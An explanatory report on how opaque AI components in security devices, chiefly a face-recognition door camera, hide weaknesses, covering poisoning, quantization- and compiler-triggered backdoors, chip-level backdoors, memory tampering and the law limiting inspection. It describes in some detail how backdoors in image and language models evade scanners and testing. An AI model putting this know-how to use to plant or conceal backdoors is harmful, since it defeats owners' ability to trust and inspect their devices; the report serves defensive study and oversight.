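# How the opacity of AI components creates security vulnerabilities in security-critical devices

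## What is an opaque AI component, and why does opacity matter for security?

An AI component is a trained model together with the software and chip that run it inside a larger device. Manufacturers now build such components into surveillance cameras, access gates, network equipment and drones. Many of these devices are security-critical, meaning that a failure would let an attacker read, alter or block something the owner has to protect. An AI component is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot examine it well enough to tell how it will behave. The manufacturer may have sealed the files, or a contract may forbid inspection. Even when everything is open to inspection, specialists sometimes cannot work out what the model will do on every input. Any of these obstacles can hide a weakness, whether someone planted it or it arose by accident in training.

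### How the component sits in the device

A camera beside the door of a secure site, such as a server hall, recognises the faces of staff and lets them in. An image sensor turns the light into a grid of numbers, and software finds the face and crops the picture around it. The model, a neural network, converts the crop into a much shorter list of numbers called a template. Two pictures of the same person give nearly the same template, while pictures of different people give templates that are far apart. A chip in the camera or on a server does the arithmetic. The component compares the new template with those it stored when staff enrolled, and if the nearest one is close enough, it sends a signal to the lock.

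Write *x* for the picture, *f_w(x)* for its template, *e_1* to *e_n* for the stored templates, *d* for the distance between two templates and *t* for the threshold. The door opens when

min_i *d*( *f_w(x)*, *e_i* ) < *t*

Everything in that line except *f_w* is simple enough to check by hand. The subscript *w* stands for the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine what it does. A face model commonly has millions of weights, set by training instead of chosen individually by an engineer. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains that programmers write out the instructions for a task in conventional software, whereas machine learning fits a mathematical model to example data. Nobody therefore wrote rules for the part of the camera that decides who counts as a member of staff.

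Security engineers sort harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, though it puts confidentiality under "privacy". For the door lock, integrity means that it opens only for staff. NIST's list of well-known failures includes systems that misidentified people wearing glasses in high-security settings. Availability means that the door opens when staff need it to. An attacker could spoil the training so that the model matches no one, or, without any inside knowledge, submit inputs that drive up the component's energy use or response time. Confidentiality covers the stored templates, the faces in the training data and the model's weights. It also covers the video of everyone who walks past, but protecting that is ordinary computer security. Lowering *t* improves integrity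 but reduces availability, because fewer strangers get in and more staff are kept out.

### Technical, legal and inherent opacity

Under technical opacity, outsiders cannot examine the component because its files, build process, chip or server are closed or unrecorded. The camera's manufacturer might encrypt the software and ship the model in a form that only its own chip can read. Or the camera could send each face to the manufacturer's server, which returns only "match" or "no match". The owner then has black-box access, which means an examiner can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the examiner can also see the architecture (the layout of the network) and all the weights. If the manufacturer never recorded which photographs it trained the model on, it has no list to hand over, even if it is willing to share one.

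A component is legally opaque when an examiner could analyse it but law or contract forbids the analysis or the sharing of its results. The site's own engineers may have the tools to unpack the camera's model file, but the licence prohibits them from doing so. Or a test laboratory may find that the camera admits strangers, but a confidentiality clause stops it from warning the other owners. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage studying vulnerabilities and disclosing them.

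COMPAS is a nearly pure example of opacity caused by secrecy, though it comes from outside security. It is a proprietary statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use even though the court could not verify the method, but required written warnings and barred judges from treating the score as decisive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that the barrier was trade secrecy, not the limits of anyone's understanding. Any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool if the company had given them access, so forced disclosure would have solved most of the problem.

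Full disclosure would not remove inherent opacity, which means that nobody can work out how the model will behave on every input even when everything is open to view. Suppose the camera's manufacturer hands over the weights, code, training photographs and build logs, and waives all licence restrictions. An engineer can now recompute any single template exactly, but cannot read through millions of weights and state which faces, in which light, with which objects in the frame, will produce a template within *t* of one on the staff list. Fernández Llorca and colleagues make the same point about lawsuits over harm from AI systems, describing the difficulties an expert would face in proving a defect even if the defendant cooperated and supplied documentation, training data and logs.

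A single camera can have all of these obstacles at once, and removing one may only reveal the next. An owner who gains the right to inspect the camera may find that the model file is encrypted, and decrypting it yields only the weights, which are hard to interpret.

### How this compares with other divisions

The best-known classification of opacity comes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 identified three sources: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, the observer's lack of technical literacy, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) and *Data over dialogue* (2025) both describe this classification. In *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), the philosopher Müller classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. Opacity is shallow when the people affected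 do not know what the system does but the institution running it could find out, standard when the expert analysts do not know either, and deep when the analysts could not possibly know.

| Kind of opacity | Nearest form in Burrell | Nearest form in Müller | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Secrecy, if somebody chose to conceal | Shallow | Files, records, access to chip and server |
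| Legal | Secrecy | Shallow | A different contract or law |
| Inherent | Scale and complexity | Standard, in part deep | No act of disclosure |

Classifications of opacity agree most on the bottom row, and nearly all of them set apart a kind that remains even after full disclosure. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) calls this "per se" opacity and contrasts it with "accidental" opacity, which comes from bad interfaces, poor documentation or institutional secrecy. The paper holds that people should reduce accidental opacity but have to manage the per se kind.

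Burrell's categories don't fully match technical, legal and inherent opacity. Her category of secrecy includes both files that the owner is technically unable to open and files that the owner is legally forbidden to open. A buyer needs an engineer for the first problem and a lawyer for the second. Secrecy also doesn't cover cases where nobody kept a list of the training data. Her category of technical illiteracy has no counterpart among the other three, which all assume a competent examiner. But many sites that buy a door camera employ nobody who could make sense of a model file, though they could hire someone who can.

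Müller's categories fit less neatly than their names suggest. His example of shallow opacity is a bank's customer who cannot learn why the bank refused a credit card, though the bank could. The owner of a sealed camera is an institution, like the bank, but is in the customer's position, because the manufacturer has the explanation. Deep opacity resembles inherent opacity, but Müller's argument for it is about data. He argues that no one can say what a dataset will reveal once somebody combines it with other data or invents a better method of analysis. That describes the camera's store of face templates very well, but whether the model will open the door to a stranger is closer to his standard opacity. The line between standard and deep opacity is also hard to hold, since he says that standard opacity already concerns what experts *can* know "even after research". He also treats Burrell's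 definition as a special case, shallow opacity, which seems right about the sentence he quotes from her first page but wrong about her third form of opacity.

His account shows more clearly than the others that opacity is a relation between a person and a system. The same camera may be opaque to its owner, partly transparent to its manufacturer and, on one decisive point, fully transparent to whoever tampered with it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) adds that opacity can also depend on time. It distinguishes systems that no human could understand in principle from systems that a competent person cannot understand in practice. One of its practical reasons is that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the last version. A camera that downloads a new model every month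 can therefore stay opaque even to a competent examiner. The paper leaves out hand-written symbolic systems and certain small models, which may be transparent.

### Planted backdoors and unplanned faults

A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted and that appears only under a condition they chose, called the trigger. In the door camera, the trigger might be a particular pattern on a lapel badge. The model matches faces correctly unless someone wears the badge, and then it matches that person to the site director. In the formula, someone has arranged the weights so that any picture containing the pattern gives a template close to one of the *e_i*, whoever is in the picture. NIST describes the most common route in research, poisoning, in which an attacker plants behaviour by adding chosen examples to the training data. Here, the attacker puts the pattern into some of the training pictures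 and later presents it to the finished system.

Some faults are unintentional. Suppose the manufacturer trained the model mostly on daylight pictures, and at dusk it begins to confuse one bearded man with another. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that vision systems can fail to recognise objects when the lighting, angle or background differs from the training data. NIST leaves such flaws out of its taxonomy, which covers only attacks. They still matter to the owner of the door, because an intruder who notices the confusion at dusk can use it as well as any backdoor. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, similarly exploit a weakness that nobody planted.

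A fault and a backdoor can both let the stranger in, but the distinction matters, chiefly because they respond differently to testing. Ordinary use triggers a fault at some rate, which a tester can estimate by photographing enough faces at enough hours. Whoever plants a backdoor picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to present, so a thousand correct decisions on ordinary faces are weak evidence that there is no backdoor. The distinction also matters for assigning blame, but the weights do not record anyone's intention, so a manufacturer caught with a backdoor can plausibly call it a fault.

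Several parties are in a position to plant one. The camera's supplier controls the training, the software and every later update. An insider at the supplier, such as someone who labels photographs or maintains the build server, can act without the company's knowledge, so even its sincere assurances may be wrong. The maker of an upstream model also has an opportunity, because few camera firms need to train a network from scratch when they can adapt one that another organisation has already trained. NIST warns that relying on pre-trained models increases exposure to this sort of tampering. The chip maker supplies the hardware that does the arithmetic, and tampered hardware can produce a wrong answer from correct weights. An outside intruder may also break into the training data, the update server or the camera itself. Fernández Llorca and colleagues count data collectors, annotators and developers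 of training frameworks among the parties to an AI product, and the camera's owner may have a contract with only one of all these parties.

### What opacity takes away

Opacity is not itself a flaw. Suppose two door cameras have identical weights, but one comes with full documentation and the other is sealed. Both admit exactly the same people. If neither has a backdoor, the sealed camera is as safe as the documented one, but its owner has less reason to believe that it is.

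In a hypothetical example, one camera in a hundred carries a backdoor, and a white-box inspection finds nine in ten of these backdoors without ever raising a false alarm. A camera that passes still has about a one in a thousand chance of carrying one. In general, if *p* is the chance before inspection and *q* is the share of backdoors that inspection catches, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). For a sealed camera, which can't be inspected, *q* is zero and the chance stays at one in a hundred. Technical and legal opacity prevent inspection, while inherent opacity allows it but lowers *q*. If inspection catches only two backdoors in ten, a clean result lowers the chance from ten in a thousand to about eight. The value of inspection therefore depends heavily on *q*, which has to be measured by experiment for real models.

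One proposed remedy is to have the system explain its own decisions. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* argues that explanation features can address both technical illiteracy and the mismatch of scale. That may be true for a clerk puzzled by a decision, but explanations help a security examiner much less. They come from the component under suspicion, and an explanation of why the door opened for one employee on Tuesday does not show how the component will respond to a badge that no one has yet worn.

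The risk from opacity also depends on what the device can do without a human. Wood and Rebera describe a security service whose opaque object-identification system flags an unarmed person as a threat. An officer looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and the mistake goes no further. If the same system were built into a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, the mistake would kill someone. Similarly, a door camera that only alerts a guard is less risky than one that controls the lock. Human review doesn't catch every mistake, though. The officer can easily see that the person is unarmed, but a guard who didn't know the site director by sight would let in the stranger with the badge. Wood and Rebera also acknowledge that a human overseer may understand the system poorly or defer to it out of habit.

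### Does secrecy protect the device?

Manufacturers can reasonably answer that a sealed camera is also sealed against attackers. NIST observes that access to the model, code or data may be crucial for the stronger, white-box attacks. If the door camera's weights were published, anyone with a computer could take their time searching for a face or a pair of glasses that passes as the director. Hall and colleagues argue for openness but grant that this idea is technically correct. If a designer takes every good precaution and also hides the design, attackers have one more thing to work out.

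They object to relying on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in *La Cryptographie Militaire* that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used". Security by obscurity is the opposite practice of hiding the design as the main defence. Hall and colleagues give two reasons for its bad reputation. It produces false confidence, since a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it. Decades of experience also suggest that closed designs turn out weaker, because outsiders cannot find the mistakes. They add the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code helps only if people study it and the developers fix it promptly.

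Keeping the door camera's workings secret also hinders its owner more than an attacker. An attacker can buy the same camera, ignore the licence and take it apart, while an owner who respects the licence learns nothing about how it works. Secrecy gives no protection against a planted backdoor, because the person who planted it already knows the trigger. It only hides the backdoor from people who might have removed it.

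The analogy with ciphers is imperfect. Cryptographers can publish a cipher's design because only a short key has to stay secret, and the user can change that key. A face model has no equivalent of the key. Hall and colleagues point out that security engineers can usually tell a system's design from the private data inside it, but that this distinction is less clear in AI because the weights carry information from the training data, so releasing them may expose the faces of real people. They also mention a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because vulnerabilities are so hard to fix once someone has found them. If that is right, publishing the camera's weights might let people find weaknesses faster than anyone could repair them. NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support much of modern cryptography.

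So a present-day face model probably fails Kerckhoffs's test, because an enemy who steals the weights does cause trouble. That is a reasonable argument for guarding weights already in use, but a poor one for keeping examiners out. Hall and colleagues stress that openness in the security tradition has never required publishing every detail to everyone, and that the practical question is what to disclose and to whom. A manufacturer could let an independent laboratory examine the door camera's weights under a duty of confidence, which would give attackers very little.

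## What can be hidden in the files, build tools and chips?

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a login program that accepted a secret password even though its source code was clean. Thompson had altered the compiler, the tool that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, to add the password when it translated the login program. Anyone reading the compiler's own source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source. An auditor could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong, although every newly built copy carried the backdoor.

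Clean source code therefore does not prove that the product is clean. The auditor also has to trust every tool used to turn that code into the product. Thompson noted that the same trick would work in lower-level tools and even in a processor's microcode. The door camera's model passes through many such tools. The manufacturer trains it, compresses it to fit the camera, compiles it for a particular chip, orders the chip from a factory, and later sends updates over the network.

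### Training and the finished file

The camera's buyer usually learns nothing about the training beyond a summary in the product literature. A manufacturer that adapted a downloaded model may not know much more. Somebody could have poisoned the training photographs or altered the downloaded model, and neither requires great resources. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in a language model from Alibaba. When the trigger appeared in its input, the model output a software project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Both cases concern language models, but a camera manufacturer that builds on somebody else's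 face-recognition network depends on its supplier in the same way.

A model file can also contain code. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), researchers showed that the export functions of TensorFlow, a common machine-learning toolkit, can embed shell commands in a saved model. An ordinary code inspection has a fair chance of finding these commands because they are a familiar kind of malicious code, but altered weights are harder to detect because they look like any other weights.

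Anyone who handles the finished file after training can edit it, so even a complete list of the training photographs would not establish that the file can be trusted. In joint guidance reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise buyers to use a cryptographic signature to confirm that they have the file its maker published before they test it. The guidance gives the reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". But the camera may run a compressed version of the file, which the original signature does not cover.

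### Compression

Training tools commonly store each weight as a 32-bit or 16-bit number. To save memory and power, manufacturers round the weights to 8 or even 4 bits, a process known as quantization. *AGENTQ* (2026) points out that current toolkits have made this a matter of setting one option. In the simplest scheme, with a step size *s*, a weight *w* becomes

*ŵ* = *s* · round(*w* / *s*)

If *s* is 0.1, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision files therefore shrink to the same compressed file. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) treats all the files that shrink to one result as an equivalence class, and proves that two members of a class can behave differently. At least one of the two must then behave differently from the compressed model they share, so a clean result at full precision cannot by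 itself certify the compressed version. The proof guarantees only some difference on some input, which could be trivial. Experiments are needed to determine whether the difference is large enough to hold a backdoor.

Compressing a model by storing its weights in fewer bits can activate a hidden backdoor. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) planted backdoors in image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger sent 9–29% of pictures to the attacker's chosen class at full precision and 96–100% after 4-bit compression. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) described a backdoor that stays dormant until the victim converts the full-precision model with the default settings of TFLite or PyTorch Mobile, two toolkits for phones and small devices. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations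 in Deep Networks* (2026) found the same pattern in image models, with the backdoor working on more than 90% of triggered pictures at 8 bits.

In those image models, the attacker needs both the compression and a trigger in the picture. Dardini and colleagues tampered with two translation models so that compression alone was enough, and tested them on translating English military messages into Ukrainian. At full precision the models never confused friend with foe in the tests, but after compression they reversed the two in up to 85.02% of cases. The messages were synthetic, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made the corruption easier to learn than it would be from real radio traffic. Whether the attack survived compression also depended on the compression scheme and the model, so an attacker who doesn't know the buyer's scheme may fail. The attack also works only if nobody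 tests the model again after compressing it.

Testing again after compression would probably catch the translator, because it would keep calling enemies allies in ordinary messages. Retesting would help less with the door camera if its backdoor needs a badge as well as compression, because the compressed model would still recognise ordinary faces correctly and the tester would still have to guess the trigger. Scanning tools may not help either. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five, and only one worked at full precision. That one failed after 8-bit compression, while the backdoors survived.

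Compression can also introduce unintended faults. The survey of architectural backdoors mentions 269 real models in a common exchange format that leaked data because a misused compression operation shared information across all the inputs in a batch. If a server checked faces from several doors together, a picture from one door could influence the result at another. An engineer who tested one face at a time would miss the fault.

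### Compilation

A machine-learning compiler turns the compressed model into a program for a particular chip. The buyer of a finished camera receives at most this program. It is harder to examine than the model because it usually lacks the functions for tracing how a change in the input affects the output, and many detection methods need those functions.

*ImpNet* (2022) applies Thompson's argument to neural networks. In this attack, a malicious compiler inserts a backdoor that is in neither the training data nor the weights, so an audit of both would not find it. The backdoor worked every time on triggered inputs and had no effect on clean ones. As in Thompson's attack, the compiler's own source code could also show no sign of the malicious behavior.

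An honest compiler can be enough too. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters: in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Compilers reorder and merge operations to make models faster. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, asked whether this could change what a model decides. Write *M*(*x*) for the scores that the original model gives to each possible answer for input *x*, and *C*(*x*) for those of the compiled model. They distinguish three standards:

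- Semantic equivalence: *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every possible input.
- Decision equivalence: the highest-scoring answer is the same for every possible input.
- Observable decision equivalence: the highest-scoring answer is the same for every input that somebody tested.

In a test with 100 random inputs per model, three widely used compilers all changed the models' numerical outputs by about a millionth or less, but never changed an answer. An engineer using this as an acceptance test would approve the compiled model. However, the test shows only that the answers match on the inputs tried. The researchers then built models in which a trigger did nothing before compilation and determined the answer every time afterwards. This worked with six models, three unmodified compilers and two kinds of hardware. On ordinary inputs, the original and compiled versions always gave the same answers, and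 four detection tools found nothing wrong with the originals. The researchers had designed the models so that the tiny rounding difference tipped a switch-like step inside the network, which changed everything after it.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a public library of models. In 31 of them they found "natural" triggers, which are inputs that nobody planted but whose answer changes when the model is compiled. This is less alarming than it sounds, because they looked for inputs on which the model's two best answers were almost tied, so that a tiny numerical difference can change the result. In the door camera, the equivalent is a face whose distance from a stored template is almost exactly *t*. An intruder would already have to nearly match the template, which a planted backdoor does not require.

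### The chip

Even thorough testing of the compiled model on an ordinary computer can miss a backdoor that depends on the camera's chip, which is often designed or manufactured by an outside company. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and such a chip, so that neither half causes harm alone.

The change to the model affects at most three neurons, the small units that each combine some inputs into one number. When the trigger is in the picture, these neurons produce unusually high numbers, but the model still gives the right answer. One added circuit in the chip watches a few bits of those numbers. When they cross a limit, another circuit adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's chosen answer. If *x'* is a picture with the trigger, *y* the correct answer and *y_t* the attacker's choice, then

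on an ordinary chip: model(*x'*) = *y*

on the altered chip: model(*x'*) = *y_t*

The attacker is the chip's designer or factory. It may use a model that it planted in a public library, or it may alter the customer's clean model during installation. Careful training by the customer does not protect against such alteration.

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets: handwritten digits, small photographs, German traffic signs and the larger ImageNet collection. In simulations of the altered chip, the one-neuron version succeeded on 100% of triggered pictures in every dataset and network, and the three-neuron version on 93–100%. Without the altered chip, the same models classified at most 0.6% of triggered pictures as the attacker's class. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points.

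Examining the model alone finds nothing because the misbehaviour isn't in the model. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse look for a pattern that makes a model answer wrongly, and this one answers correctly even when the trigger is present. Neural Cleanse and another scanner flagged none of the altered models, but they also missed the ordinary backdoor used for comparison, which weakens that evidence. Two detectors that look for suspicious inputs, using full access to the model, give a fairer comparison. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.89 or higher against the ordinary backdoor and about 0.5 against HAMLOCK. The one-neuron version also succeeded every time after retraining, because a triggered picture with the right answer looks like good training data.

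Testing the complete camera is better in principle, because there the trigger does produce a wrong answer, but only if the test includes the trigger. Two detectors that needed only the complete system's inputs and outputs still did little or no better than guessing. The chip can also contain a counter that keeps the backdoor inactive until the device has made a set number of decisions, which could be more than any test includes.

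The paper is less convincing about the hardware. Its abstract calls the added circuits undetectable, but the researchers argued that hardware tests would be impractical and did not run any. They produced the circuits with commercial design software and did not report making a chip. The circuits added at most 0.1% to the chip's area. Extra power use was negligible for two of the three designs but reached 3.4% for the third, which a careful laboratory might be able to measure. The researchers pasted the trigger, a square of three by three pixels, into digital images, so they did not test whether a camera could pick it up from a badge. The attack would also need adapting for a face camera, which produces a template, whereas their classifiers produced a score for each answer. The researchers exclude general-purpose graphics chips and acknowledge that such attacks have not been widely observed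 on AI chips in use.

HAMLOCK shows that a device can be compromised even when its model is clean, but it does not show that the altered chip is undetectable. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, who co-wrote the paper, said an effective defence could combine checks of the finished chip with monitoring of the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

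### Memory while the device is running

An attacker can alter a model's weights after the device has loaded them into memory, even if the chip and the stored model are both sound. An October 2026 CNN report, carried by Scripps News, described a demonstration by Eclypsium, a hardware security firm in Portland. Its researchers remotely altered a model's weights in memory on an Nvidia computing platform and greatly raised the probability the model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

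The attack has demanding preconditions. The attacker generally must be on a network that reaches one of two auxiliary computers in a server. These are the data processing unit, which handles networking and similar tasks, and the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators manage the machine remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. Nvidia replied that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as any other direct memory access attack, in which one device reads or writes another's memory without going through its processor.

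Nvidia's reply and Eclypsium's claim are compatible, because the attack route is old but now reaches a model whose answers people rely on. An earlier talk by Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, had already shown how to get past the secure start-up of an Nvidia data processing unit and attack the host's memory from there. These attacks matter for the door camera if the matching happens on a server, since a self-contained camera normally has neither auxiliary computer.

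Attackers can also exploit physical effects in memory chips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so intensively that bits in neighbouring rows flip. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes such an attack on an Nvidia graphics chip, in which one flipped bit in the exponent of a weight could ruin a model's accuracy. The exponent sets a number's scale, so a single flip can turn a 32-bit weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) summarises follow-up work that gained read and write access to the graphics chip's memory. Both attacks leave the stored file intact, so a check of its signature would still succeed.

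### Updates

An update can put the camera through the whole process again. The owner typically sees a new version number and perhaps a line about improved recognition. Tests of the old version are weak evidence about the new one, even if the update is small. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) studied adapters, which are small files that adjust a large model without replacing it. The attacker supplies only the adapter and changes neither the trusted base model nor the compression method. The harmful behaviour appears when the user compresses the base. An engineer could confirm that the base is genuine, test it with the adapter at full precision, and still approve a combination that misbehaves once the base is compressed for the device. The study concerned language models, and a camera manufacturer may well send whole new models instead of adapters, which would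 give the owner even more to check.

Refusing all updates is a poor answer, because updates also repair faults.

### Encrypted models and remote services

An owner who wants to examine the model may find it encrypted. Suppliers sell encryption as a security feature. SecEdge, for instance, advertises a product that keeps models encrypted and authenticated from delivery to deployment on edge devices. Authentication makes it harder for an outsider to replace the model, but it shows only that the camera runs the file its maker approved. It does not reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when the maker approved it.

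Newer schemes tie the decryption key to the state of the hardware. In the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, a key broker releases the key only after the machine has proved cryptographically that it meets the model builder's conditions. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) quotes an OPAQUE executive saying the standard "protects the model from the customer". According to the article, however, a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the chip. The public test suite checks the protocol's logic on synthetic evidence, not on the hardware a customer would use.

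Encryption doesn't keep out every attacker either. Researchers at NC State worked out the architecture and layer details of a model running on a Google Edge TPU, a commercial chip for small devices, and used them to build a close substitute. Such a substitute may be quite useful to an attacker developing adversarial examples, but it doesn't reproduce the original weights, so an owner couldn't use it to inspect the camera's own model.

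If the camera sends faces to the manufacturer's server, the owner has no copy of the model. The manufacturer could replace the model, compress it differently to save money, or move it to other chips, and the owner would still see only "match" or "no match". It could also run one model for a test laboratory and another for customers. The owner may notice a change in the answers by submitting the same set of test faces every day, but this will not reveal a backdoor that none of those faces triggers.

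Help Net Security's report on the Microsoft and Nvidia guidance describes an advantage of remote services: models that stay with their provider often come with safeguards and security monitoring that a buyer who downloads the weights may have to supply. A small site with no security staff may be safer with a competent provider it trusts than with a model file it cannot maintain.

### What documentation or access would cure

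| Where the problem lies | What would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records from the time of training | Poisoned pictures that look ordinary |
| Compression | The compressed model itself, with the settings used | Backdoors that also need a trigger in the input |
| Compilation | The compiled program and the exact compiler | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Chip | Physical examination of finished chips | Chips outside the sample |
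| Memory | The server's security settings and logs | Flaws in the protections |
| Encryption | A key for an independent examiner | Inherent opacity |
| Remote service | Access to the live server and notice of every change | Inherent opacity, and changes the provider conceals |

Access helps most with the problems caused by compression, because it lets testers run their tests on the model that the camera will use. Encryption is also technically easy to deal with, since the manufacturer has the key and could give it to an independent laboratory. But if the manufacturer kept no training records, it may have to train a new model from documented data.

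Documentation is least useful for checking the chip. The design files describe what the factory should have made, and in HAMLOCK's scenario the attacker is the factory or the designer. An examiner would have to compare the finished circuits with a design from a source the attacker does not control. Examining a chip layer by layer normally destroys it, so the owner could have other chips from the same batch examined, but not the one that will run the camera.

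## What does the law keep closed to inspection?

An engineer who can decrypt the door camera's model file may still break a law or a contract by doing so. Trade secrecy, licence terms and the law on digital locks restrict private examiners, and clauses in trade agreements restrict governments.

### Trade secrets and licence terms

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The camera manufacturer's weights, training data and source code can all qualify. The law forbids obtaining a secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, and forbids people who learned it in confidence from passing it on.

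The law does not generally forbid taking apart a product one has bought. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year lets a lawful owner observe, disassemble and test a product unless the owner has accepted a valid duty not to. Both laws also contain exceptions for whistleblowers. An employee of the manufacturer who found a planted backdoor could report it confidentially to officials in the US as a suspected crime, or reveal it in Europe to protect the public interest. An employee who found only that a camera works poorly at dusk would have a weaker claim to protection, because selling a mediocre camera may not be illegal.

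The duty not to reverse engineer the product usually comes from the licence. The licence is a contract, so it binds only those who accept it, but anyone who installs the camera's software normally has to. American courts have often enforced such terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a federal appeals court held that customers can sign away a freedom to reverse engineer that copyright law would otherwise leave them.

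Bans on publishing test results are easier to challenge. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using a notice that barred customers from publishing reviews without its consent. Since 2016 the US Consumer Review Fairness Act has voided terms in standard contracts that prevent individuals from publishing performance assessments, though it still lets sellers protect trade secrets. The act gives little help to a company that negotiates the purchase of forty door cameras.

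### Digital locks in the United States

Breaking encryption can also violate Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, which generally forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Unlike a licence, Section 1201 binds people who never agreed to it. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

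One exemption covers good-faith security research. The version in the Federal Register (2024) took effect on 28 October 2024 for three years. It applies to computer programs on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer or network whose owner or operator has given permission. The researcher must:

- act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability;
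- work in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public;
- use the findings primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of device or its users;
- avoid using or keeping the findings in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

Research that meets these conditions can still break other laws, and the rule names the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The exemption does not override a licence, and it covers only the act of circumvention. Section 1201 separately bans supplying circumvention tools to others, and the Librarian cannot lift that ban.

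A site that owns the door camera and decrypts its model in a laboratory to look for a backdoor fits this wording fairly well. However, a file of weights may not count as a "computer program". In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register noted that nobody has conclusively determined whether copyright protects generative AI models. If copyright did not protect the camera's weights, section 1201 would not protect them either, but the manufacturer may well have encrypted ordinary copyrighted software along with them.

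Another doubt concerns what counts as a vulnerability. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) summarise a workshop of security and legal experts and describe deep uncertainty on this point. They ask, for instance, how to tell an attack from someone wearing sunglasses to make facial recognition harder. The answer is easier for a lock than for most AI systems, since any input that lets a stranger in defeats its purpose.

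### The 2024 decision on AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters, including the Hacking Policy Council, widened the request to other AI systems and to "trustworthiness" research, which covers harmful outputs that may have nothing to do with security. The existing exemption might not protect such work. The Register agreed that the research was socially important and probably did not infringe copyright, but recommended against the new exemption, and the Librarian refused it.

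The main reason was that section 1201 did not cause the obstacles the supporters described. Their evidence concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, which run on their providers' servers. Even without section 1201, a provider could suspend a researcher's account, limit the number of queries or change the model without notice. The U.S. Copyright Office also doubted that researchers circumvent an access control, in the legal sense, when they write a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The supporters' draft would have protected research on a service only with its operator's permission, but a researcher who has that permission does not need the exemption.

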